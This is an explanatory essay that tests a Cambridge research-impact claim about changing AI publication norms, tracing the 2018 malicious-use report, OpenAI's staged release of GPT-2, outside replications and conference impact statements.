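# How academic advocacy on catastrophic risk has changed the publication of AI research and the assessment of AI risks

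## The claim of changed norms and how it can be tested

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Since about 2018, academics who study these risks have pressed developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to be more careful about releasing technical details, and have pressed both developers and governments to assess the dangers of an AI system before its release.

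In 2021 the University of Cambridge submitted the work of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The submission included an impact case study, *Existential Risk*, a short document describing what the research had changed in the outside world. In it, CSER takes credit for "changing international norms" on how researchers publish their work on AI and how risks are assessed.

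A norm is an expectation a community shares about what its members should do, so that anyone who departs from it owes the others a justification. A publication norm concerns what researchers release (papers, code, data, trained models, training details), to whom and when. One company withholding one result is therefore not a norm, though it may be the start of one.

### What Cambridge and Oxford submitted

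CSER's evidence begins with a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which it wrote with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and others. According to the University of Cambridge, the report encourages more care and patience in publishing results and suggests that researchers may sometimes need to assess risks before they publish. In early 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, delayed the publication of some results, "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The delay started a wide debate, and behaviour across the AI community changed as a result. CSER researchers then worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI technologists, on more detailed publication guidance.

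The case study cites only one source for the debate and the change in behaviour, a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI. It has other evidence for the 2018 report's reputation, such as a citation by a House of Lords committee, but a citation proves only that somebody knew of the report. The Partnership had collaborated with CSER on the guidance in question, so its programme lead was not an outside observer. Under the assessment's rules, a testimonial had to indicate whether its source took part in delivering the impact or was reporting on it, according to Ulster University's *REF 2021 Guidance Summary*. Universities gave such evidence to the REF team to hold securely in case of an audit, as the University of Greenwich's *REF3* notes explain, and the published case study does not quote this testimonial.

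The claim also has stronger support on publication, where OpenAI's delay is at least an event, than on risk assessment. The only evidence on risk assessment is the 2018 report's suggestion that such assessments may be necessary in some circumstances, and the assertion that OpenAI had begun to follow that suggestion. The word "international" is based on the phrase about the AI community as a whole.

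Calling the advice "the CSER recommendation" also overstates CSER's role. The 2018 report has 26 authors. Four appear in the staff table of Cambridge's case study, and another four appear in the table of the University of Oxford's *AI*, a parallel submission that covers FHI.

The University of Oxford listed the same report among FHI's underlying research but did not credit it with changing publishing practice. Its claims start with *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestselling book on the dangers of very advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. Oxford credits the book and FHI's later work with changing public understanding, informing parliamentary committees, shaping company policies and drawing philanthropic money into AI safety. In one example that bears directly on norms, a House of Lords committee recommended that funders require grant applications to show awareness of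 how AI research might be misused, after Bostrom testified in October 2017 and FHI sent written evidence.

Oxford's evidence on companies is weaker, consisting largely of talks, joint papers and a 2020 report on how AI developers can make verifiable claims. Oxford describes FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" as contributors to that report, but its own staff table lists Brundage as leaving the university in August 2018. Oxford also cites OpenAI's promise to adopt several of the report's recommendations as evidence of FHI's influence, but OpenAI led the work on the report, so the recommendations were largely its own.

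### Why universities claim impact

The REF rewards claims like these with money. REF 2021 (2019) defined impact as an effect on, change or benefit to the economy, society, public policy and similar areas "beyond academia". Expert panels graded the case studies up to four stars. Times Higher Education's *REF 2021* (2022) reported that impact counted for 25 per cent of the result in 2021, up from 20 per cent in the previous round in 2014.

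Collett (2024), in *What is the value of four star REF outputs*, used published funding allocations to calculate what a top grade was worth. In the panel that includes philosophy, where both universities entered these case studies, a four-star case study brought in around £60,000 in 2023–24. The 2021 results will probably determine funding for eight years, which would bring the total to about £480,000 if budgets stay the same. The sum rises with the number of staff in the submission. Cambridge entered the equivalent of 72.6 full-time staff in philosophy, against 17.5 at the London School of Economics, so a four-star case study at Cambridge probably brought in more than the typical amount.

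Such incentives affect how people write. In *Crucial! New! Essential!*, Hyland (2023) found even more hype in case studies from the 2014 round than in ordinary research writing. The University of Cambridge has since repeated CSER's claim, in almost the same words, on its public page *Existential risk*.

The panel's verdict cannot settle the matter either. Four of the six case studies in Cambridge's philosophy submission received four stars, according to the University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021*, but Cambridge does not name the four. The official record, REF 2021's *Results and submissions*, gives only the spread of grades for each university, with four stars for 66.7 per cent of Cambridge's impact in philosophy and 43.8 per cent of Oxford's. Even a top grade would not strictly have established that the research caused the impact, because the panels accepted that the link between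 the two can be indirect and non-linear, according to Bournemouth University's guidance for its staff, *REF frequently asked questions* (2019).

### What AI researchers published before 2018

Testing whether norms have changed requires a baseline, and the best contemporary description comes from Bostrom, one of the advocates. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he wrote that most leading developers worked with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, where anyone can read a paper before peer review. Sometimes they also released the source code, which made it easier for outsiders to replicate and build on the work. The same companies gave away software platforms for building machine-learning systems, and the newly founded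 OpenAI had included openness in its name.

Some of the reasons for this were idealistic. Academic science has long treated findings as common property. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

Other reasons for publishing were commercial. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers, so a company that wanted to hire the best ones had to let them publish. Giving ideas away could also make commercial sense if the company sold something that the ideas made more valuable, or if rivals needed time to copy them. Bostrom added that firms do original research partly to keep up with the state of the art. A company that publishes for commercial advantage may stop when the advantage goes, whatever academics advise.

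### The case for holding back

The idea that true information can be dangerous has a long history in weapons research. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard in general terms as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm.

He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable person needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an attacker has a huge number of methods to choose from and a discussion that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search.

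The attention hazard is a problem for the advocates themselves, since a report on how criminals might misuse AI could help criminals. Bostrom acknowledged that thinking about a risk might do more harm than good, and warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire by drawing attention to its value. His paper catalogues the harms information can do, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious they were, or how they compared with the benefits of information. He said both questions would need answers before anyone drew policy conclusions.

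Six years later, Bostrom applied this kind of thinking to AI, though he was concerned more with a race between developers than with misuse by criminals. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise ready. A developer with a long lead can spend the six months, but one in a close race would lose the lead to somebody less careful. The same applies if safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

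He also gave weight to the arguments for openness. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. It lets outsiders work on safety, and they may be less prone to wishful thinking about a system than the people who built it. Competitors also have less reason to cut corners on safety if they expect to share in the benefits even when they lose.

His conclusions were therefore selective:

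- Openness about safety techniques was good almost without qualification, so long as it did not reveal too much else.
- Openness about a developer's values, goals and governance was generally welcome.
- Openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, and so more dangerous, around the time when advanced AI arrives.

In 2017 he thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, and he did not ask anyone to stop publishing. He observed that information released early might have spread anyway before it became dangerous. A project could start open and close later, but a promise of openness that the developer can withdraw does little to reassure anyone.

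In *Clopen AI*, a post on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community. Before 2018, then, there were terms for the dangers of publication and an analysis of the trade-offs, but no agreed rule for AI researchers to follow.

### The centres, their funders and their routes to influence

The organisations behind this work are few and closely connected. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. FHI was Bostrom's institute at Oxford until the university closed it in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside FHI in 2018 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute combines research with public campaigning, and one of its co-founders wrote a testimonial for CSER's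 case study.

Private philanthropy has supplied much of the field's money. The largest source in the two submissions is the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to set up. According to the University of Oxford, it had committed about $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI by late 2020. Oxford counted this money as an impact of Bostrom's book, citing a statement from the funder. Smaller foundations also commission work. The Global Challenges Foundation, for example, paid for two CSER reports on global risk in 2019. Public bodies contribute too, including the European Research Council, which supported Bostrom's paper on openness.

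Ideas travel from these centres to the people who decide by several routes:

- Reports and workshops: CSER and FHI brought experts together at a workshop in 2017, and its findings went into the 2018 report.
- Moves into companies and government: Brundage, the 2018 report's first author, went from FHI to OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who worked with Dafoe at Oxford, later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute.
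- Advisory and drafting roles: CSER made two written submissions to the European Commission on its 2020 white paper on AI.
- Peer review: from 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to describe the wider effects of their work.
- Public ratings: the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices.
- Open letters: in 2023 the same institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

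Advocates and AI developers also had a good deal of personal contact. Bostrom spoke at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2014, and he thanked its three founders for comments on his 2017 paper. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that such informal means of steering a field deserve as much attention as regulation. Her account of how AI researchers organised themselves relies heavily on Haydn Belfield, who was on CSER's staff, so it partly reflects the advocates' view of their own work.

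### Terms for release and for risk assessment

Advocates have usually asked for something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A trained AI model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A more cautious developer can use staged release, which means publishing smaller or weaker versions first and studying misuse before publishing stronger ones. Or it can offer structured access, which lets people use the model through an interface the developer controls without giving them the weights. These choices arise because AI research is often dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm.

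A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example through the misuse of biology or a cyberattack. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that links levels of capability to specific safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers report their tests and safeguards in a system card, or model card, published with the model. A safety case is more demanding because it must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its practices.

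### Uptake and attribution

CSER's claim can be tested against eight developments since 2018. Five concern publication: OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model, ethics rules at AI conferences, the disclosure of training details, open-weight models, and data for AI in biology. The other three concern risk assessment by companies, by governments and by outside evaluators. Each test has to establish whether a norm changed and whether advocacy helped to change it.

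The first is uptake, which has three levels. A norm is stated when the people it concerns endorse it, for example in a policy or public commitment. It is practised when they act on it repeatedly, and the strongest evidence of this is that they do so even when it puts them at a disadvantage. It is enforced when a body such as a regulator or a conference can penalise those who ignore it.

Molecular biology went through all three levels in the 1970s. Paul Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to defer certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as is known, laboratories complied, although Sundaram notes that Berg expected the pause to delay or even end some worthwhile research. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines that became the basis of much regulation in the United States and elsewhere. AI researchers imitated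 the event in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles, but a list of principles on its own reaches only the first level.

Showing that the advocacy caused a change is harder and takes four checks. The simplest is whether the advocacy came before the change. The 2018 report came before OpenAI's delay in 2019, but so did many other things. A company policy or law that cites the advocates, uses their terms or copies their thresholds is better evidence, but an organisation can cite a report to support something it had already decided to do.

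Overlap of people between university centres and companies is ambiguous evidence of influence. When a researcher moves from a centre to a company that then adopts the centre's proposals, the route of influence is easy to see, but the company may have hired someone who already shared its views. It can also be hard to distinguish the adviser from the company being advised, as with the 2020 report that OpenAI led and then promised to follow.

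The last check is whether something else, most importantly commercial secrecy, explains the change equally well. As Bostrom noted in 2011, many firms depend on knowing things that their competitors do not, and a company can protect a trade secret while citing safety. The two motives predict different behaviour. A firm guarding its lead will withhold whatever competitors could use, harmless or not, whereas a firm worried about misuse should withhold what is dangerous and remain fairly open about the rest, especially its safety methods.

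A public incident is another possible cause, and dates can help test this. If nothing changed in the years after a proposal but much changed in the weeks after an accident, most of the change should be attributed to the accident. Fear of regulation is a third possible cause. Critics of the 1975 conference have asked whether the biologists acted first mainly to forestall stricter rules from outside, and the same question applies to AI companies that write their own rules.

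## The 2018 report on malicious use and the staged release of GPT-2

CSER claims a link between the 2018 report and OpenAI's decision a year later to hold back most of GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Both events are well documented, so the report's proposals can be compared with what OpenAI did.

### What the report proposed about openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI against other people over roughly the next five years. It covered automated phishing, drone attacks, mass surveillance and targeted propaganda. It excluded the possibility that AI might eventually outperform humans at everything and the danger of a careless race between developers. Although an existential risk centre helped to lead the report, it is mostly about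 threats much less severe than existential ones.

Openness was one of four areas that the authors picked out for further research. They accepted that the norm in machine learning strongly favoured openness and that this had clear benefits. But publishing every new capability also increases the power of tools available to attackers, so they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding, or not publish it at all. They suggested looking into several mechanisms:

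- **Pre-publication risk assessment.** Researchers in sensitive areas, such as computer security, would assess the dangers of a result before deciding how much to release. The authors wondered whether this was premature while few critical systems relied on AI.
- **Central access licensing.** A company would let customers use a capability, such as image recognition, as a service without showing them how it works. This is an early version of structured access. The authors asked how long it could last once cheaper computing let other people build the same thing.
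- **Selective sharing.** Researchers would pass some results only to organisations with good information security and suitable ethical standards. A tool for finding flaws in software might go to trusted defenders first.

The authors also wanted to learn from other dual-use fields, particularly the debate among biologists about experiments that make organisms more dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues framed nearly all of this as questions, writing that they wanted to foster discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". They warned that developers might use concerns about misuse to excuse secrecy when their real motive was competition, and they asked anyone who adopted more restrictive practices to publicly explain why. They also doubted that restricting code would be enough on its own, since some researchers would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted.

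CSER's later account summarises the report's advice fairly, but is less accurate in describing OpenAI as following a "recommendation". The closest of the report's four formal recommendations is that researchers should let concerns about misuse influence their priorities and norms. None of the four is to delay or withhold results. The executive summary is more strongly worded than the chapter it summarises, describing a need to rethink norms on openness, "starting with pre-publication risk assessment". Somebody who read only the summary could reasonably take that as advice. But the chapter's list of mechanisms does not include releasing a model in progressively larger sizes, as OpenAI went on to do.

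### How OpenAI decided to hold GPT-2 back

The most detailed account of the decision is Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, and also used blog posts and arguments on Twitter. He studied three attempts to change how researchers share their work: the release of GPT-2, the controlled interface to its successor GPT-3, and new ethics rules at conferences. He was affiliated with FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI, so he was not a complete outsider, but his interviews include many of OpenAI's critics.

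OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018 and trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model used an existing method but was larger than its predecessors and wrote far more coherently. In OpenAI's best-known example, a researcher typed two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story in the style of a news report, with a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz leading the expedition. Getting text this good often took several attempts.

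A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the worry grew as staff experimented with the model. Some people urged him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. That winter he generated fake news about Brexit on his laptop in an airport, and was struck by how good it had become.

OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. The same man argued that if publication norms did not start to change while the stakes were low, the field would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter. Then in January 2019 researchers at Google, writing about a related system, listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish as usual and wanted to frame the discussion first.

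On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest version of GPT-2. It held back the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, lists the main fears as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. In the February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that it might be the wrong one.

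OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 gave no release timetable, though the company promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not explain until May that it was carrying out a "staged release". It released the versions in order of their number of parameters, or weights, starting with the smallest, because larger models tend to write more reliably.

| Date in 2019 | Size of model released | Released alongside it |
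|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a draft agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four groups of outside researchers earlier access to the larger models. This resembled the selective sharing that the 2018 report had raised as an option. Under OpenAI's template agreement, a partner could use the model only for an approved project, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement tightly limited OpenAI's liability but set no limit on the partner's.

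### What the partner studies found

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it generate the rest, and selected the most readable results. Readers found the text from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found text from the two larger models credible around 75 per cent of the time, statistically similar to the score for real *New York Times* articles.

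Hand-picked samples show what the model can do with human help, but a spammer would want to avoid picking them by hand. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script filtered out the obvious failures. They also split credibility into clarity, accuracy and believability. Readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The gap in credibility between the two largest models was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions, which suggests that the models OpenAI had released by August already provided most of the gain, and that withholding the final model after that gave little protection.

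Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism tested whether GPT-2 could be used to produce extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned (further trained) separate copies of the model on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. The models quickly learned each ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda, with occasional lapses. For example, a white supremacist model briefly produced text attacking Christianity, probably because its training text included a manifesto that presented such arguments to rebut them.

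Other work examined whether software could detect machine-written text. OpenAI's simplest detector, tested on an equal mix of human and machine text, was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest model. Even that accuracy is of limited use where machine text is rare. If one post in a hundred on a website came from a machine and the detector was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of post, it would wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine post it caught.

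Fine-tuning also made detection harder. When OpenAI used the original GPT-2 to recognise text from a version retrained on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from between 83 and 85 per cent to 76 per cent. The Middlebury group, using a detector from another laboratory, also saw a steep drop for its extremist models. But that detector almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few positive results from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

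OpenAI also monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had built a working tool, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement, which made it a mild case of Bostrom's attention hazard. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not discuss their plans on public forums.

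### Replication by outsiders

Staged release works only if nobody else releases an equivalent model first. Several groups had the skills to train one, and the computing power would have cost about $25,000 to $50,000.

The first test came in late May 2019 from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where Rowan Zellers and his colleagues had built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Human raters found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the training code but initially withheld the largest version from the public. Zellers sent the full model to researchers who emailed him, after vetting them by searching for their names on Google.

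In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had recreated the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained the risks of disinformation in more detail. Leahy was moved by the call but not persuaded.

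A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the safety of very advanced AI, made a different argument. He told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it was important to establish a norm of caution before much more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to become famous for breaking that norm. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

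Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their copy in August. They wanted to show that an attacker could do the same. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, mostly on unnecessary experiments, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a particular style or subject. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. It gave the lack of observed misuse as one reason, but the senior staff member Shevlane interviewed admitted that the number of similar models had also contributed.

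Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that staged release added about four to seven months before a malicious person could download a model of this quality.

### Why the field could not coordinate

Shevlane traces the failure to the way AI research works. Researchers are spread across many organisations. The more than 1,000 papers accepted at one leading conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 of them. Universities supply much of this work and have little power to stop an academic from publishing. Researchers' careers depend on publishing, and a warning that GPT-2 was dangerous immediately became an interesting research question. Progress also comes in small steps, so by the time a laboratory notices a worrying capability, most of what others need to reproduce it has already been published.

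Some companies had reasons to help the replicators. Every copy described above used Google's cloud computing service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing large models running on its chips, because anyone who built on the work would find it easiest to rent the same chips. The Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. The chip maker Nvidia, which competed with Google for this business, published code for training a model five times the size of GPT-2 but did not release the trained model.

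Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement, OpenAI also did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems. They were largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going, and recommended better channels of communication between organisations.

Companies nevertheless coordinated better than universities. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back at least one model in 2019 or 2020. Shevlane points out that companies can review papers before publication and give orders to their staff, and that they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal. He could not get interviews with the researchers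 behind many of these quieter decisions. The explanation that Nvidia and Microsoft were reacting to the concerns about GPT-2 comes from an OpenAI employee, who had an interest in believing it.

### The objections of 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. It was moving away from its non-profit structure and raising capital at the time, and journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before other scientists could. One researcher joked on Twitter that the model must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Shevlane replies that no laboratory can easily avoid this suspicion, because a powerful new capability brings both risk and scientific credit, and anyone who warns of the risk also seems to be claiming the credit. That is true, but it means outsiders can tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch only by whatever evidence the laboratory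 shares.

OpenAI also shared too little for many academics. Zellers believed the greatest danger lay in keeping the model from researchers, who would then have no defence ready when attackers built their own models. OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a mid-sized model, but without the weights or the option to change how it chose its words, the group could not use it for their research, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access, so OpenAI's restrictions led both groups to build the kind of copies it was trying to prevent.

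OpenAI's defenders answered that giving researchers access to the model could settle only some of the questions. One member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal to detect machine-written text but had no idea how somebody might use it to topple governments in East Africa. Another researcher compared Zellers's argument to claiming that wide access to early nuclear technology would have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. Even a perfect detector protects nobody unless websites pay to run it and readers care about the result. Shevlane accepts these points but concludes that a better way of giving researchers access would have strengthened staged release.

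Solaiman and colleagues, drawing on a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone about the misuse of synthetic media, suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models. They noted that each additional partner made a leak more likely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Researchers who depend on a developer for access may be afraid to publish unflattering findings, and an independent board would ease that fear.

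There was also little evidence of danger, as OpenAI more or less admitted. Critics said GPT-2's writing was too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist, and nine months of monitoring did not prove them wrong. The best reply was the one that had persuaded Leahy, that GPT-2's staged release was practice for more dangerous models. This is a reasonable argument for trying out a procedure, but it is hard to refute, because practice can be worthwhile whether or not the model is dangerous. For the same reason, it can't be used to decide which models should go through the procedure.

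Others objected that AI scientists cannot control what happens to their work. Salesforce's researchers argued that a language model's effects depend mainly on the people who later adapt it, and that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that because training a large model costs far more than adapting it, a developer that pays for training has real influence over how others use the model, and loses that influence once it publishes the weights.

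### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Both sides borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied with the security profession's usual arguments that attackers will find the flaw anyway and that defenders need to know about it. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended releasing CTRL by arguing that the dangers made openness more important.

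Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these lessons may not carry over to AI. Publishing a discovery can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them, and which group it helps more varies by field.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and on whether they can understand and apply what they read. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to have made it.

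How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether it brings more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much that solution would cost to put in place everywhere.

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company, which can often write a correction, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since new flaws appear in software constantly and are usually easier to find than a scientific discovery is to make. Publishing the details once the patch is ready therefore gives attackers little they can still use, and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

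In some buildings, every room has its own key and a master key opens all the doors. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out the master key from any one of the ordinary keys. Attackers could use the method immediately, while owners had no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the whole system, which meant paying for new locks and giving up the convenience of a master key. Until an owner did so, any tenant who had read the paper could get into every room.

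Some cases in biology are even harder, because research on how to make a virus that resists vaccination may help an attacker without helping anyone develop a defence.

The potential for misuse of GPT-2 was more like a flaw in locks than a flaw in a browser, because no patch could stop people from believing plausible text. The available defence was to detect generated text, but fine-tuning made detection less reliable, and each website would have to adopt it separately. However, well-funded attackers could train their own models, so withholding GPT-2 would hardly affect them. Solaiman and colleagues expected their policy to work mainly on people with low or moderate skills and resources, and Shevlane and Dafoe's argument implies the same.

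In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe rejected one of the most popular arguments for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back. They said researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is attractive as a moral rule, but in 2019 the rest of the field had no obligation to make the same decision.

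Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which they acknowledged might outweigh a net increase in misuse.

### Outside pressure or one network

OpenAI employees helped write the 2018 report, which is hard to reconcile with the implication in CSER's account that academics made a proposal and a company adopted it. Three of the 26 authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI when the report appeared. Clark went on to lead the company's policy team through the GPT-2 release. Brundage, who moved from FHI to OpenAI later in 2018, is the second author of the company's report about GPT-2. Haydn Belfield of CSER commented on a draft of that report.

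According to Shevlane, some of OpenAI's staff were already thinking about the problems of open publication when the 2018 report appeared. In April 2018, about two months later, OpenAI published a charter that said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". No other prominent AI laboratory was saying this publicly. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it quoted the charter as the precedent for its release decision. One person who had co-written the report and worked at OpenAI told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to act on them.

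This looks more like one network of people acting both in academia and at OpenAI than like outside pressure on the company. The academics may still have had some influence. The workshop behind the report took place in February 2017, more than a year before the charter, and OpenAI's staff may have developed their views partly through working on the report. The report also made "malicious use" a more definite category, and OpenAI put this danger first when it announced GPT-2. But FHI, CSER and OpenAI all contributed to the report, and the evidence does not show how much was due to CSER. OpenAI's own experience with the model and its fear that Google would publish first would probably have been enough to prompt some kind of restriction.

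Commercial secrecy explains the GPT-2 decision less well, because a company protecting its lead would have had little reason to publish the method, give away software for detecting the model's output, and release the full weights within nine months. Publicity is a more plausible commercial motive, and the available evidence does not rule it out.

The best evidence that a norm had begun to form comes from people outside the network. AI21 followed a schedule that it thought unnecessary. Zellers at first withheld his largest model, partly because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". Salesforce did not follow OpenAI's schedule, but it felt obliged to explain itself at length and consulted the Partnership on AI first. The Partnership's staff gave it a list of questions but made no recommendation. Salesforce answered the questions, kept its answers confidential and released the model.

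The Partnership had also held a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019, where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree, but one senior figure from a major laboratory left interested in adding such a check to their company's review process. By the end of 2019, some developers had stated the norm and several had practised it for a few months, but nobody could enforce it.

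Staged release remained an option for developers. OpenAI used it again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and learned from the early versions that people were using CLIP to help generate pictures, which OpenAI had not prioritized in its planning. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by offering access through its own servers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

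## Impact statements and ethics review at AI conferences

OpenAI could not make anyone follow the example it set with GPT-2. The organisers of AI conferences have more power, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers into a few prestigious ones. In 2020 the organisers of one of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. They also introduced ethics reviewers and warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds even if the science was good.

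### Where the requirement came from

The idea came from computer scientists outside the catastrophic-risk centres. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), Brent Hecht and colleagues, who were worried about privacy, democracy and jobs, complained that researchers described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They proposed using peer review to correct this, since reviewers already act as gatekeepers. A NeurIPS 2020 organiser told Shevlane that a colleague had passed this proposal to that year's programme chairs, and that it made a lot of sense to them. The conference website also linked to the proposal, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021).

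Ethics review had a more immediate cause. Several papers accepted at the 2019 conference drew complaints on Twitter, and the organisers told their successors to deal with the problem. One described a system that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher condemned it as transphobic. Another offered a way to predict whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. In Shevlane's reading, critics mainly objected that the papers rested on dubious assumptions about people. To find ethics reviewers, the 2020 organisers asked senior researchers on algorithmic fairness and the ethics teams of company laboratories for names.

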